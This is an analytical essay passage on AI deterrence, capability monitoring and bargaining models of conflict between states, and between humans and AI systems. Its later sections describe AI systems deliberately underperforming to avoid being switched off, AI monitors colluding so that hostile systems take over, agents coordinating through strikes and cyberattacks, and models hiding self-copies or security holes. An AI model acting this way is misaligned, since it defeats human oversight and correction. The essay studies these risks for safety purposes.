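Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are vulnerable enough for this to work. Large data centres are hard to bury because they give off so much heat, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it has to know who attacked, whereas a saboteur acts before the dangerous AI exists and can deter rivals even if nobody can prove who did it.

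But the saboteur has to know when to act. The August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers, which warned against judging AI progress by chips and data centres, argues that states can't observe each other well enough to know this. A breakthrough could come before a rival noticed it. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many sites, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models. Chinese laboratories were probably harder to infiltrate. Spying could itself raise tensions, because an agent who can see how far a project has got may also be able to steal its methods.

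According to the critique, these difficulties could lead either side to strike first, because each fears that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close. Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the critique, still considers MAIM a useful starting point. He wants states to track more signs of progress, such as new algorithms and movements of talent, and to set clear thresholds for action.

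Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause a war, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would want to sabotage one another even if no one had named the practice, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make it less chaotic. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unregulated race to MAIM. But it doesn't show that the inspections would be accurate enough, and the verification methods they rely on are still at an early stage.

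In RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different criticism. They doubt that even a believable threat would deter a determined state. Such a state would lose its programme whether it obeyed the threat or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage failed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have other choices. Rivals could direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, especially an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The state could then continue by safer methods. If it instead protected itself against sabotage, it would have to divert money and effort from research, and its rivals would see that it was refusing to compromise.

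Their answer is convincing for states that would settle for slower progress, but less convincing for states that believe only the first superintelligence will matter, which are the ones MAIM most needs to deter.

Experts also disagree about whether states should make their AI projects harder to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to attack them, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable. But Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers restraint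 and resilience to threats of preventive war. A resilient country could also tolerate more uncertainty about its rival, because it would have less to lose by waiting for better evidence.

### Warning time

How long a government can wait depends on how much a rival could achieve between inspections. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and about 1.7-fold between quarterly inspections.

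| Capability doubles every | Growth between yearly inspections | Between quarterly inspections | Between monthly inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.06-fold |

If both countries improve at the same rate, their relative strength may hardly change. The table shows how out of date the last inspection could be if only one of them kept improving, or if one hid its progress.

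Governments also need time to confirm what they have found and decide what to do. If a secret project takes six months, quarterly inspectors may not find it until three months in. If analysts then need two months to be reasonably sure, leaders have one month left for talks. Yearly inspectors might arrive after the project is complete.

Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, even monthly inspections would be too infrequent, and inspectors would have to look for preparations, such as a company building the software that its AI researchers would use. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need to set the limit earlier, but argue that inspections would help enforce it.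 Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both sides are guessing how much warning there would be.

### When most alarms are false

Faster inspections create more chances for false alarms. Suppose that 2 per cent of years contain a secret sprint, an attempt to pull far ahead before a rival can react. Suppose also that monitoring catches 90 per cent of sprints but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without a sprint.

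In 1,000 such years, there would be 20 sprints, and monitoring would catch 18. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 years. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, would be right. Over ten years in which neither country sprinted, a government would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one false alarm. If both governments ran such systems independently, the chance that at least one of them saw a false alarm would be 64 per cent.

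If monitoring is good enough to deter sprints, they become rarer, and a larger share of alarms are false. A government that attacked at every alarm would then mostly be attacking a rival that wasn't sprinting, but if it ignored alarms, its rival could sprint without fear of attack.

The two-period example suggests how sure D should be that R is cheating before it attacks. Suppose an innocent R would leave D's chance at 0.8, and a cheating R would reduce it to 0.1. If R were willing to concede the whole of the first prize to avoid war, D should attack only if it thought R was more than 64 per cent likely to be cheating. After a single alarm, that likelihood is only 27 per cent. R could keep the peace by offering 0.79 in the first period instead of the usual 0.64, but an innocent R would then be conceding more because of a false alarm.

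A second check could make the evidence much stronger. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, two alarms in a row would correctly indicate a sprint about 87 per cent of the time. The two checks would both catch 81 per cent of sprints, which is still above the 58 per cent needed to deter R in the earlier calculation. False double alarms would occur about once in 400 quiet years. However, two checks that rely on the same satellite images or the same informant may make the same mistake. The second check also takes time, which a government may not have if the sprint is short.

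Governments could also reduce false alarms by making military AI easier to recognise. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to have distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. These features would help an inspector tell a new commercial service from a military project, but would do less to reveal a company secretly automating its own research.

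### Limiting the pace as well as watching it

Monitoring can help enforce a limit on how fast R's power grows, because R would have to break the limit while D was still strong enough to respond. It can't make R share the prize after D has become too weak to object. In the two-period example, an agreement that kept D's later chance of winning at 0.35 or above would prevent the war. R would also gain, because it would keep 0.72 at peace, compared with the 0.32 it could expect from fighting.

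Slowing the shift isn't always enough. If there are eleven yearly periods instead of two, and D's chance of winning falls by 7 percentage points a year from 0.8 to 0.1, war at the start is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 11 = 7.04 to D. The most D can get by waiting is the whole prize for one year, plus what it could gain by fighting a year later with a 0.73 chance of winning, which comes to 1 + 0.73 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.84. So D still attacks at once. If its chance fell by no more than 4.5 points a year, it would accept peace. A limit on pace therefore has to keep the total shift small, or give the weaker side enough time to catch up or improve its defences.

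Sarah Kreps, also writing for Perry World House, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AI that matches people across most tasks. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer than slowing down because it would shorten that period. Her argument is a good reason not to agree to a limit without monitoring, since such a limit would prolong the uncertainty. If inspectors could show each government where the other stood, a slower pace would create less uncertainty and give both more time to react.

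Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could do that. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice of whether to race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. They think verification could provide the trust, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. Vaynman and Volpe, however, think military and civilian AI are closely connected and often identical. The companies now closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe, though a separate government project would be easier to distinguish.

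Scher and colleagues propose limiting the size of training runs and restricting research into algorithms that could lead to superintelligence, though inspectors would find research harder to check than chips. They warn that rapid feedback loops in AI research could make reliable monitoring impossible, and that this risk grows the longer governments wait. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so both countries would have to accept the limits.

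If the two governments agreed on a pace of one doubling a year, capability would grow by only about a fifth between quarterly inspections. Inspectors would then have a better chance of checking an alarm twice before either government had to decide whether to act on it.

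## When could monitoring make conflict more likely?

Two rivals may be at peace because one fears the other is strong and so, to be safe, makes generous offers. A test can remove that fear even when the other rival is in fact strong.

### A test that ends caution

In the earlier one-offer example, A makes the low offer only if it thinks B is less than about 55 per cent likely to be strong. If A instead puts that chance at 60 per cent, and 60 out of every 100 opponents like B really are strong, A always makes the generous offer of 0.48, B accepts, and there is no war.

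Now give A the test that is right 80 per cent of the time.

- The test gives a result of "strong" for 48 of the 60 strong opponents and, wrongly, for 8 of the 40 weak ones. Of these 56 opponents, 86 per cent are strong, so A still makes the generous offer.
- It gives a result of "weak" for the other 44. Only 12 of these, or 27 per cent, are strong. A makes the low offer, and those 12 fight.

The risk of war rises from zero to 12 per cent. As before, A takes this risk knowingly. Its average return rises from 0.52 to about 0.57, so A would want the test even if it knew that the test would cause wars. The test reduces the weak opponents' average share from 0.48 to about 0.29.

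| How often the test is right | Risk of war if 40% of opponents are strong | Risk of war if 60% are strong |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 95% | 2% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Testing AI capabilities makes a cautious government more likely to start a war, especially if the test is poor. If a government would have gambled on war anyway, a fairly good test makes it less likely to start one. Bas and Schub's results suggest that governments are often cautious. Some of that caution would remain after any AI test, because no test can show whether other countries will join the war.

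As with false alarms, a second, independent check would help. If A retested the 44 opponents that had tested as weak, with the same accuracy, about 10 of the 12 that were actually strong would now test as strong, as would about 6 of the 32 that were weak. A would make these 16 the generous offer again, since 60 per cent of them would be strong. The risk of war would fall to about 2 per cent.

### Learning one's own strength in secret

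A government that secretly tests its own models can learn something its rival doesn't know, and this can prevent a deal between them. Suppose neither A nor B knows whether B is weak or strong, and both consider the two equally likely. War is then worth 0.36 to B on average, so B will accept a deal worth that much. If B tests its models and finds that it is strong, it will accept no less than 0.48.

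Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa analyse a more general version of this problem in *Learning When to Fight* (2026). They point out that when a state doesn't know its own strength, an offer just good enough for it to accept also gives it the most reason to find out, because new information is most likely to change an evenly balanced decision.

In the model, war is most likely when B needs a moderate amount of resources to learn its own strength. If learning takes too many, B never does it and accepts A's offer. If it takes few, A can be sure that B has learned its strength, so A adjusts its offer. In between, A doesn't know whether B knows. A might offer 0.24, expecting B to have tested itself and to accept if it turned out to be weak. If B hadn't run the test, it would still expect 0.36 from fighting and would refuse, even if it was in fact weak, leading to a war that the test would have prevented.

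Gibilisco and colleagues find that uncertainty can help peace only if it is mostly about a state's own costs of fighting. When it is about relative strength, which is what AI tests would measure, more uncertainty leads to more war. They cite research which found that doubts about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict in the fifteenth century, until demonstrations in battle led states to agree.

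Two governments could prevent one-sided knowledge by releasing their results at the same time. Each could first send the other a hash of its results, so that neither could change them after seeing the other's. One government could still read its rival's results and then refuse to release its own, so a neutral office might have to hold both sets.

A government could also test its models many times in secret and submit whichever result suited it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this tactic in a general model that isn't about war. In that model, a public promise to run a particular experiment loses some of its value if the audience is unsure how many extra experiments the person making it can run, and that person could gain by choosing among the results. An outsider could run one agreed test instead, but would need access to the unreleased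 models.

The closest precedent for simultaneous release is New START's regular exchange of data. The United States and China haven't tried it with AI results.

### Races between rivals who can see each other

Better information could also make AI accidents more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed research ability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

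The winner's AI then works properly with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time. The model also includes *enmity*, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The disaster in this model is an accident, and no team attacks another. A hurried developer might release an AI system that broke into foreign networks by itself, which could start a conflict, but the calculations don't include that possibility.

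When two teams with enmity of 1 know each other's ability, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can't choose a safety level above 0.3, or its rival could overtake it by taking no precautions. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe, so the danger comes from close races. If each team instead knows only its own ability, weak teams take the biggest risks, so a disaster is likely only if both happen to be weak.

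The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Neither team knows any abilities, even its own | Each team knows only its own ability | Each team knows both abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Sharing information raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent when the teams are bitter rivals. It lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent in the second row, where the teams care less about losing and differ less in ability.

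These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state's chance of winning the race is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where its lead is its score minus its rival's, and m, called *decisiveness*, is how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

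Information about a rival then has opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In the main numerical example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, the race is safer if the states know each other's capabilities when m is below about 6, and safer if each knows only its own when m is above that.

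Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it rises as researchers become surer what they must do to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission at the time. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the bomb would take. If AI development follows the same pattern, sharing results would be safest early and most dangerous near the end of the race, when governments would probably be most eager to see them.

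The historical cases in the same paper suggest that revealing capabilities can either prevent a race or speed one up. The Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile build-up by proving how few missiles it had. But when it openly launched Sputnik, the United States hurried to respond and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since a space race could never have caused a disaster on the scale assumed in the model.

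The calming effect of a wide gap is also uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap makes a race more dangerous when enmity is high. A government that learned it was far behind a bitter rival might take greater risks to catch up.

Monitors could report broad bands instead of exact scores to make close races less dangerous. If they said only that two countries were less than a year apart, neither country would know whether the gap was two weeks or ten months, and they might not know which of them was ahead. Countries more than a year apart would still learn that they were. However, "less than a year" might alarm countries enough that they start cutting corners. Neither race model includes bands, though Armstrong and colleagues mention fuzzy information as a possible extension.

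### What secrecy is worth to a state

Even states that begin with no secrets have reasons to create some. In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori show how this happens when states can arm before they bargain.

In the one-offer example, B starts out weak but can become strong by secretly spending 0.1. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.48, and B would do better not to spend the 0.1. If A were sure that B hadn't armed, it would offer 0.24, and B would do better to arm and fight, which would be worth 0.48 − 0.1 = 0.38. Since neither belief can last, B has to be unpredictable. B arms about 55 per cent of the time, and A makes the low offer about 42 per cent of the time. They fight when both happen, so the risk of war is about 23 per cent.

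If A could see whether B had armed, there would be no war. But B would then always arm, because it would get 0.38 if A saw that it was strong and only 0.24 if A saw that it was weak. Monitoring would therefore prevent some wars but lead to more arming. B would average 0.38 with or without monitoring, so it would have little reason to help set it up.

Secrecy can also protect states that haven't armed. For example, a powerful state might gain 1 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 2 by attacking an armed one. It would then attack only if it thought the chance that its target was armed was less than a third. If 40 out of 100 possible targets were armed and it couldn't tell which, it would attack none of them. If inspectors revealed which 60 were unarmed, it would have reason to attack those.

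Those 60 countries might then decide to arm. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström argued in 2008 that ambiguity can substitute for weapons, since a state that keeps its rivals guessing has less need to build them. Saddam Hussein relied on this ambiguity to deter Iran, but it didn't protect him from the United States. In the bargaining model, a state exposed as weak would make concessions and avoid a war. Exposure is more dangerous when the attacker wants something the government won't concede, such as its own removal.

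A strong state might be expected to welcome a way of proving its strength. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) describes a case from the American Civil War. In September 1862, John Wilder was defending Munfordville, Kentucky, for the Union. He had refused several demands to surrender because he didn't believe the Confederates outside had an overwhelming force. When they let him ride along their lines and count their guns, he saw that they did, and surrendered without another battle.

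However, Lindsey argues that states may refuse to reveal their strength even when they can prove it at no cost, because an opponent who knows less is more likely to choose the wrong defence. Suppose B could use AI to attack either A's ports or its power grid, and A has enough skilled defenders for only one. B wins 30 per cent of the time if A defends the target B attacks and 60 per cent if A defends the other. If A has to guess, war is worth 0.36 to B on average.

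If B proves what its AI can do, A can work out where the attack will come, so war is worth only 0.24 to B. A peaceful settlement that split the savings from avoiding war evenly would then give B 0.34. B does better by keeping its AI's capabilities secret and fighting. A could still prevent the war by offering 0.36, but A doesn't know how much B expects to gain from surprise, and B won't reveal this.

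Weak states can gain from secrecy in the same way. In 1943, the Allies tricked Germany into thinking they had a large army ready to invade Greece, so Germany moved forces away from Sicily, where the Allies planned to land. Overestimating an opponent can therefore also lead to war, if the opponent expects to gain more from the mistake by fighting than by negotiating.

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* describes a related problem, in which a strong state pretends to be weak during a crisis so that it can surprise its enemy if war breaks out. Lindsey thinks that a free and convincing way to prove strength would solve this problem, but not always the one Lindsey describes. If he is right, better tests will persuade some states to reveal their capabilities, but others will refuse however good the tests are.

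### Disclosure with conditions

Economists have a more hopeful theory, called *unravelling*. If people can prove how strong they are, the strongest will do so. Others then assume that anyone who stays silent is weaker, so the next strongest have a reason to prove their strength too, and so on until only the weakest are silent. A reliable test could therefore give governments a reason to disclose their capabilities without any treaty.

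*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how monitoring can fail to prevent war. In its example, Country 2 could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors from Country 1, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places was its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't risk a surprise attack if it had to guess the place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it knew the place, it would attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war if Country 2 is strong but Country 1 thinks that unlikely.

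DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side disclose its information only if the other has committed to disclose its own and to carry out an agreed settlement. For example, Country 2 would admit inspectors only if Country 1 had committed not to exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, the two sides could reach any settlement that left each at least as well off as it would be if the other punished it for refusing. This includes settlements that avoid war altogether.

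They also design computer programs that could make these commitments. Each program simulates the other to check whether it would disclose and co-operate, and does the same if so. Since both programs do this, they could go on simulating each other for ever. To prevent this, each program has a small chance of co-operating without checking, which makes it slightly exploitable.

The programs would need to read each other's code without seeing secrets too early. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete everything if either copy tried to send out more. Each side would still have to prove that its agent ran the code it had shown.

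No government or existing AI system can make commitments this reliable, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. A treaty can forbid inspectors to pass on what they learn about a weak point, but a government can break the treaty after reading their report. Conditional disclosure is supported by a mathematical proof, but no states have tried it.

Researchers have tested some simpler ideas about disclosure in laboratory experiments. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) varied how far participants could commit themselves and whether the information they sent was verifiable. Participants broadly responded to commitment as the theory predicted, although some didn't. The participants had much less to lose than a government deciding whether to reveal a military secret.

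Governments may not always need such strong commitments. Country 2 could safely let inspectors in if they could measure its strength without finding its weak point. The coarse bands suggested for close races could also help here, because they can give a weak state a reason to take part.

In the earlier case, 40 of 100 opponents are strong. Suppose both sides now trust a perfectly accurate tester, which puts the 40 strong opponents and the 20 strongest of the 60 weak ones in an upper band, and tells A only which band each opponent is in. Two-thirds of the upper band are strong, so A offers everyone in it 0.48. A offers the other 40 opponents 0.24, which they accept because they are weak. There are no wars. A's average share rises from 0.584 without a test to 0.616, and B's rises from 0.336 to 0.384. If the tester told A each opponent's exact strength, there would also be no wars, but A would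 take the whole gain.

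## Would monitoring help prevent a conflict between humans and AI systems?

Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war, so he wants people to monitor AI capabilities closely. However, the testers would be examining AI systems that might one day fight them.

### Why the two sides might disagree

Goldstein considers AI systems of roughly human-level power that reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He thinks conflicting goals could easily arise because developers don't write a model's goals directly. They reward it during training, and it may learn a goal that earned rewards but isn't the one they wanted.

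He gives seven reasons why the outcome of a war with such systems would be hard to predict. Four concern the AI systems themselves. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and researchers have little insight into how a model reaches its goals. A model that is predictable in tests may do something surprising elsewhere, and AI systems could make decisions in nanoseconds. The other three reasons concern the war. The two sides might fight over data and large parts of the internet instead of territory. Familiar weapons might not work, since germs and nerve gas, for example, don't affect software. Neither side could learn from earlier wars of this kind, because there haven't been any.

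Uncertainty alone wouldn't stop a deal, because two sides that found the war equally hard to predict might both put their chances at 50 per cent and settle. Goldstein therefore gives three reasons to expect them to disagree about the odds: AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, either side may bluff, and people may be overconfident because many of them doubt that AI systems could ever be more than docile tools. Leaders who believed this would in effect put humanity's chance of winning at 100 per cent.

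In the bargaining model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, leaders this confident would insist on at least 80 per cent of it. The AI side would accept the rest only if it thought its chance of winning was 25 per cent or less. Test results could make such leaders less confident, even if the AI side didn't believe the results or never saw them. For example, a minister who had read how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would find it harder to think of AI systems as docile.

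### Goldstein's remedies

Besides better tests and war games, Goldstein recommends more *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from the calculations inside it. Developers have an advantage here that governments don't have over each other, because they can record every number inside their models, while no government can record everything happening in a foreign general's brain.

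He also suggests building AI systems that analyse data much as humans do, so that both sides reach similar estimates. There is some evidence that this wouldn't be enough. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between ten language models. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the opening speeches to 83 per cent at the end, and in 62 per cent of the debates both models put their chance at 75 per cent or more.

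Prasad and Nguyen then made models debate identical copies of themselves. Two copies of a model presumably weigh evidence in the same way, but their average estimate of their chance of winning still rose from 64 to 75 per cent. The models seem to have favoured whichever side they were on. People do this too, and college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65 per cent on average. An AI system that reasoned like a human might therefore be overconfident too.

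### Do AI systems know their own strength?

A government usually knows more about its own forces than its rivals do, but an AI system may not know more about its own abilities than its testers do.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. All of them were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing them, except in the Claude family.

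In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. All the models made fairly rational choices given their own estimates of their chances of success, so their bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates.

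In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The benchmark marks some correct solutions as wrong, which may explain some of this overconfidence.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. After a model finished a task, a second copy of the model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

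| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points |

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points. Asking for estimates during the work helped less. Claude's average estimate fell to 17 per cent by three-quarters of the way through, which was too low. It fell by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed.

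If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the two sides can reach a deal only if their estimates of the chance of winning differ by no more than 25 points. The gap would be larger than that if people judged the war correctly and an AI system misjudged it by as much as any of these models misjudged its code. But nobody has measured how well models predict the outcome of a conflict, and these models are much older than the ones that broke into AISI's hardest network in late 2026.

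### What an AI system might know that its testers don't

Even an overconfident AI system could know things about its abilities that outsiders can't find out, though most of the evidence suggests that it knows few. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama3-70B was no better than an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-72B, at predicting which exam questions Llama would answer correctly. After both were trained on a record of Llama's past answers, Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's were right 78.2 per cent of the time.

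Other experiments have tested how well models predict their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models are better than small ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies are their own.

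Two papers provide evidence on the other side. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour more than another model's explanation does, even when the other model is stronger. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the numbers inside three small models to predict whether the models would answer questions correctly. At first, one model's numbers were about as useful for predicting another model's success as for predicting its own, because the models mostly succeeded on the same questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own numbers predicted its success about 5 per cent better than the other model's did for facts, but no better for mathematics.

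Even that small advantage came from numbers that the researchers could read. Testers with full access to a model and a long record of its performance may therefore understand its abilities about as well as it does. But the model could still be hiding other things, such as a security hole it had found in a military network or a copy it had made of itself on a computer that nobody was watching. Repeating the usual tests wouldn't reveal either.

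### A reason to look weak

In the one-offer example, a strong B wants A to know that it is strong, because A will then offer more. An AI system might want to hide its strength, since people who learn how strong it is may switch it off.

Mohseni (2026) models this problem in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Suppose highly capable AI systems are fairly rare, and people would halt any they recognised. If continuing to run is worth 10 to such a system, and testers catch 30 per cent of those that hide their ability, hiding is worth 7 on average, so the system will hide if it gives up less than 7 by doing so. Mohseni shows that every highly capable system then hides, whether or not it shares human goals. Catching a system pretending to be weak would therefore give testers no evidence about whether it was hostile.

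Models' overconfidence may, for now, help testers detect deliberate underperformance. Suppose a model predicts it can solve 90 of 100 tasks but can solve only 60 of those 90. To score 45, it tries 45 of the 90 at random and deliberately fails the rest, so it solves only about 30. If similar models usually score around 50, a score of 30 will look suspicious. Barkan and colleagues think such mistakes would probably be large enough to detect in the models they tested, but they warn that models could quickly become better at predicting which tasks they can solve.

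Mohseni advises against using capability alone to decide whether to halt an AI system. If systems could keep running by showing that they were both capable and safe, those that shared human goals would have a reason to perform well. A hostile system would then try to look safe, so this works only if testers are good at judging goals.

Who does the checking also matters. METR's team at OpenAI left much of its analysis to AI agents, and Mohseni's model suggests a danger in this. Suppose AI systems that share human goals leave a fifth of their resources to people, while hostile ones keep everything and so spread faster. Suppose also that monitors catch 80 per cent of the hostile systems and take half their resources. A hostile system then loses 40 per cent on average, more than the fifth it saves by not sharing, so hostile systems die out.

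But suppose the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, and hostile ones don't report each other. Once half the systems are hostile, monitors catch only 40 per cent of the hostile ones, and the expected loss falls to 20 per cent. Beyond that point, hostility becomes the better strategy and hostile systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

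### Should the AI system see its results?

To bring the two sides' estimates of the AI system's strength together, people would have to tell the system how strong it was. That might or might not help, depending on whether the system had overestimated or underestimated its strength.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and people know the AI system's true chance of winning.

- If the true chance is 20 per cent but the system believes it is 70 per cent, it demands at least 0.56 of the prize. People will concede at most 0.36, so there is no deal. Results that lowered its estimate to 45 per cent or less would make one possible.
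- If the true chance is 60 per cent but the system believes it is 30 per cent, it will settle for 0.24. Once it learns the truth, it will want at least 0.48.

In the second case, people would still do better to concede as much as 0.68 than to fight. But leaders who had always thought of the system as company property might refuse, and the results would then have caused a war. Even if the leaders agreed, people would be at least 0.24 worse off than if they had kept quiet.

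There is some evidence that models can learn from such information. Prasad and Nguyen told models debating their own copies that they had exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning. The models' estimates of their chances averaged 50 per cent at the start and rose only to 57 by the end, compared with 75 for models that weren't told the odds. If two sides in a war each put their chance of winning at 75 per cent, they could make a deal only if war would destroy at least a third of the prize. At 57 per cent each, an eighth would be enough. Barkan and colleagues' results with job offers were less encouraging, since some models kept making the same mistake after repeated failures.

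These models had little reason to doubt what the researchers told them. An AI system in a real dispute would know that people benefit if it thinks it is weak. It might trust a record of its attempts that it could check, or a test that it could repeat, but a detailed record could also show it how to do better next time.

Sharing only the discouraging results wouldn't solve the problem, because a system that usually heard about its failures would learn something when it heard nothing. Keeping everything secret wouldn't be possible either, because AISI and others publish many of their results, and a model with internet access can read them. A fixed rule, such as always releasing the overall score and never the method, would at least prevent a system from learning anything from the choice of what to release.

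### Is there an AI side to bargain with?

The bargaining model has two sides, but AI systems might be thousands of separate agents with different goals. Goldstein thinks they could fight without a government, and he describes how they might come to act together. They could begin by going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pool money in cryptocurrency, vote online and use cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules. He also thinks the conflict might look more like a civil war than a war between states.

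Goldstein suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they would find it harder to co-ordinate. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't agree to rush him together. Variety would make the AI side weaker, but it could also leave people with nobody to negotiate with, because making peace requires someone who can accept a deal and make the others keep it.

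If testers examined only one model at a time, they wouldn't learn how many AI systems would join a conflict or how well those systems would work together. Monitoring would also need to include tests in which large numbers of agents could communicate.

### When AI systems no longer need people

Goldstein leaves AI systems far stronger than humans out of his argument, and compares a conflict with them to people stepping on ant-hills. Tests might show when AI systems were approaching that level, but the results wouldn't give people anything to bargain with.

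Humans and AI systems of roughly equal strength might still fight even if they agreed about who would win. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib describe a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Each side's payoff is 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Both already know all the payoffs, so better information wouldn't change the outcome.

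Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Humans and AI systems could then trade repeatedly, and an attacker would lose the future gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

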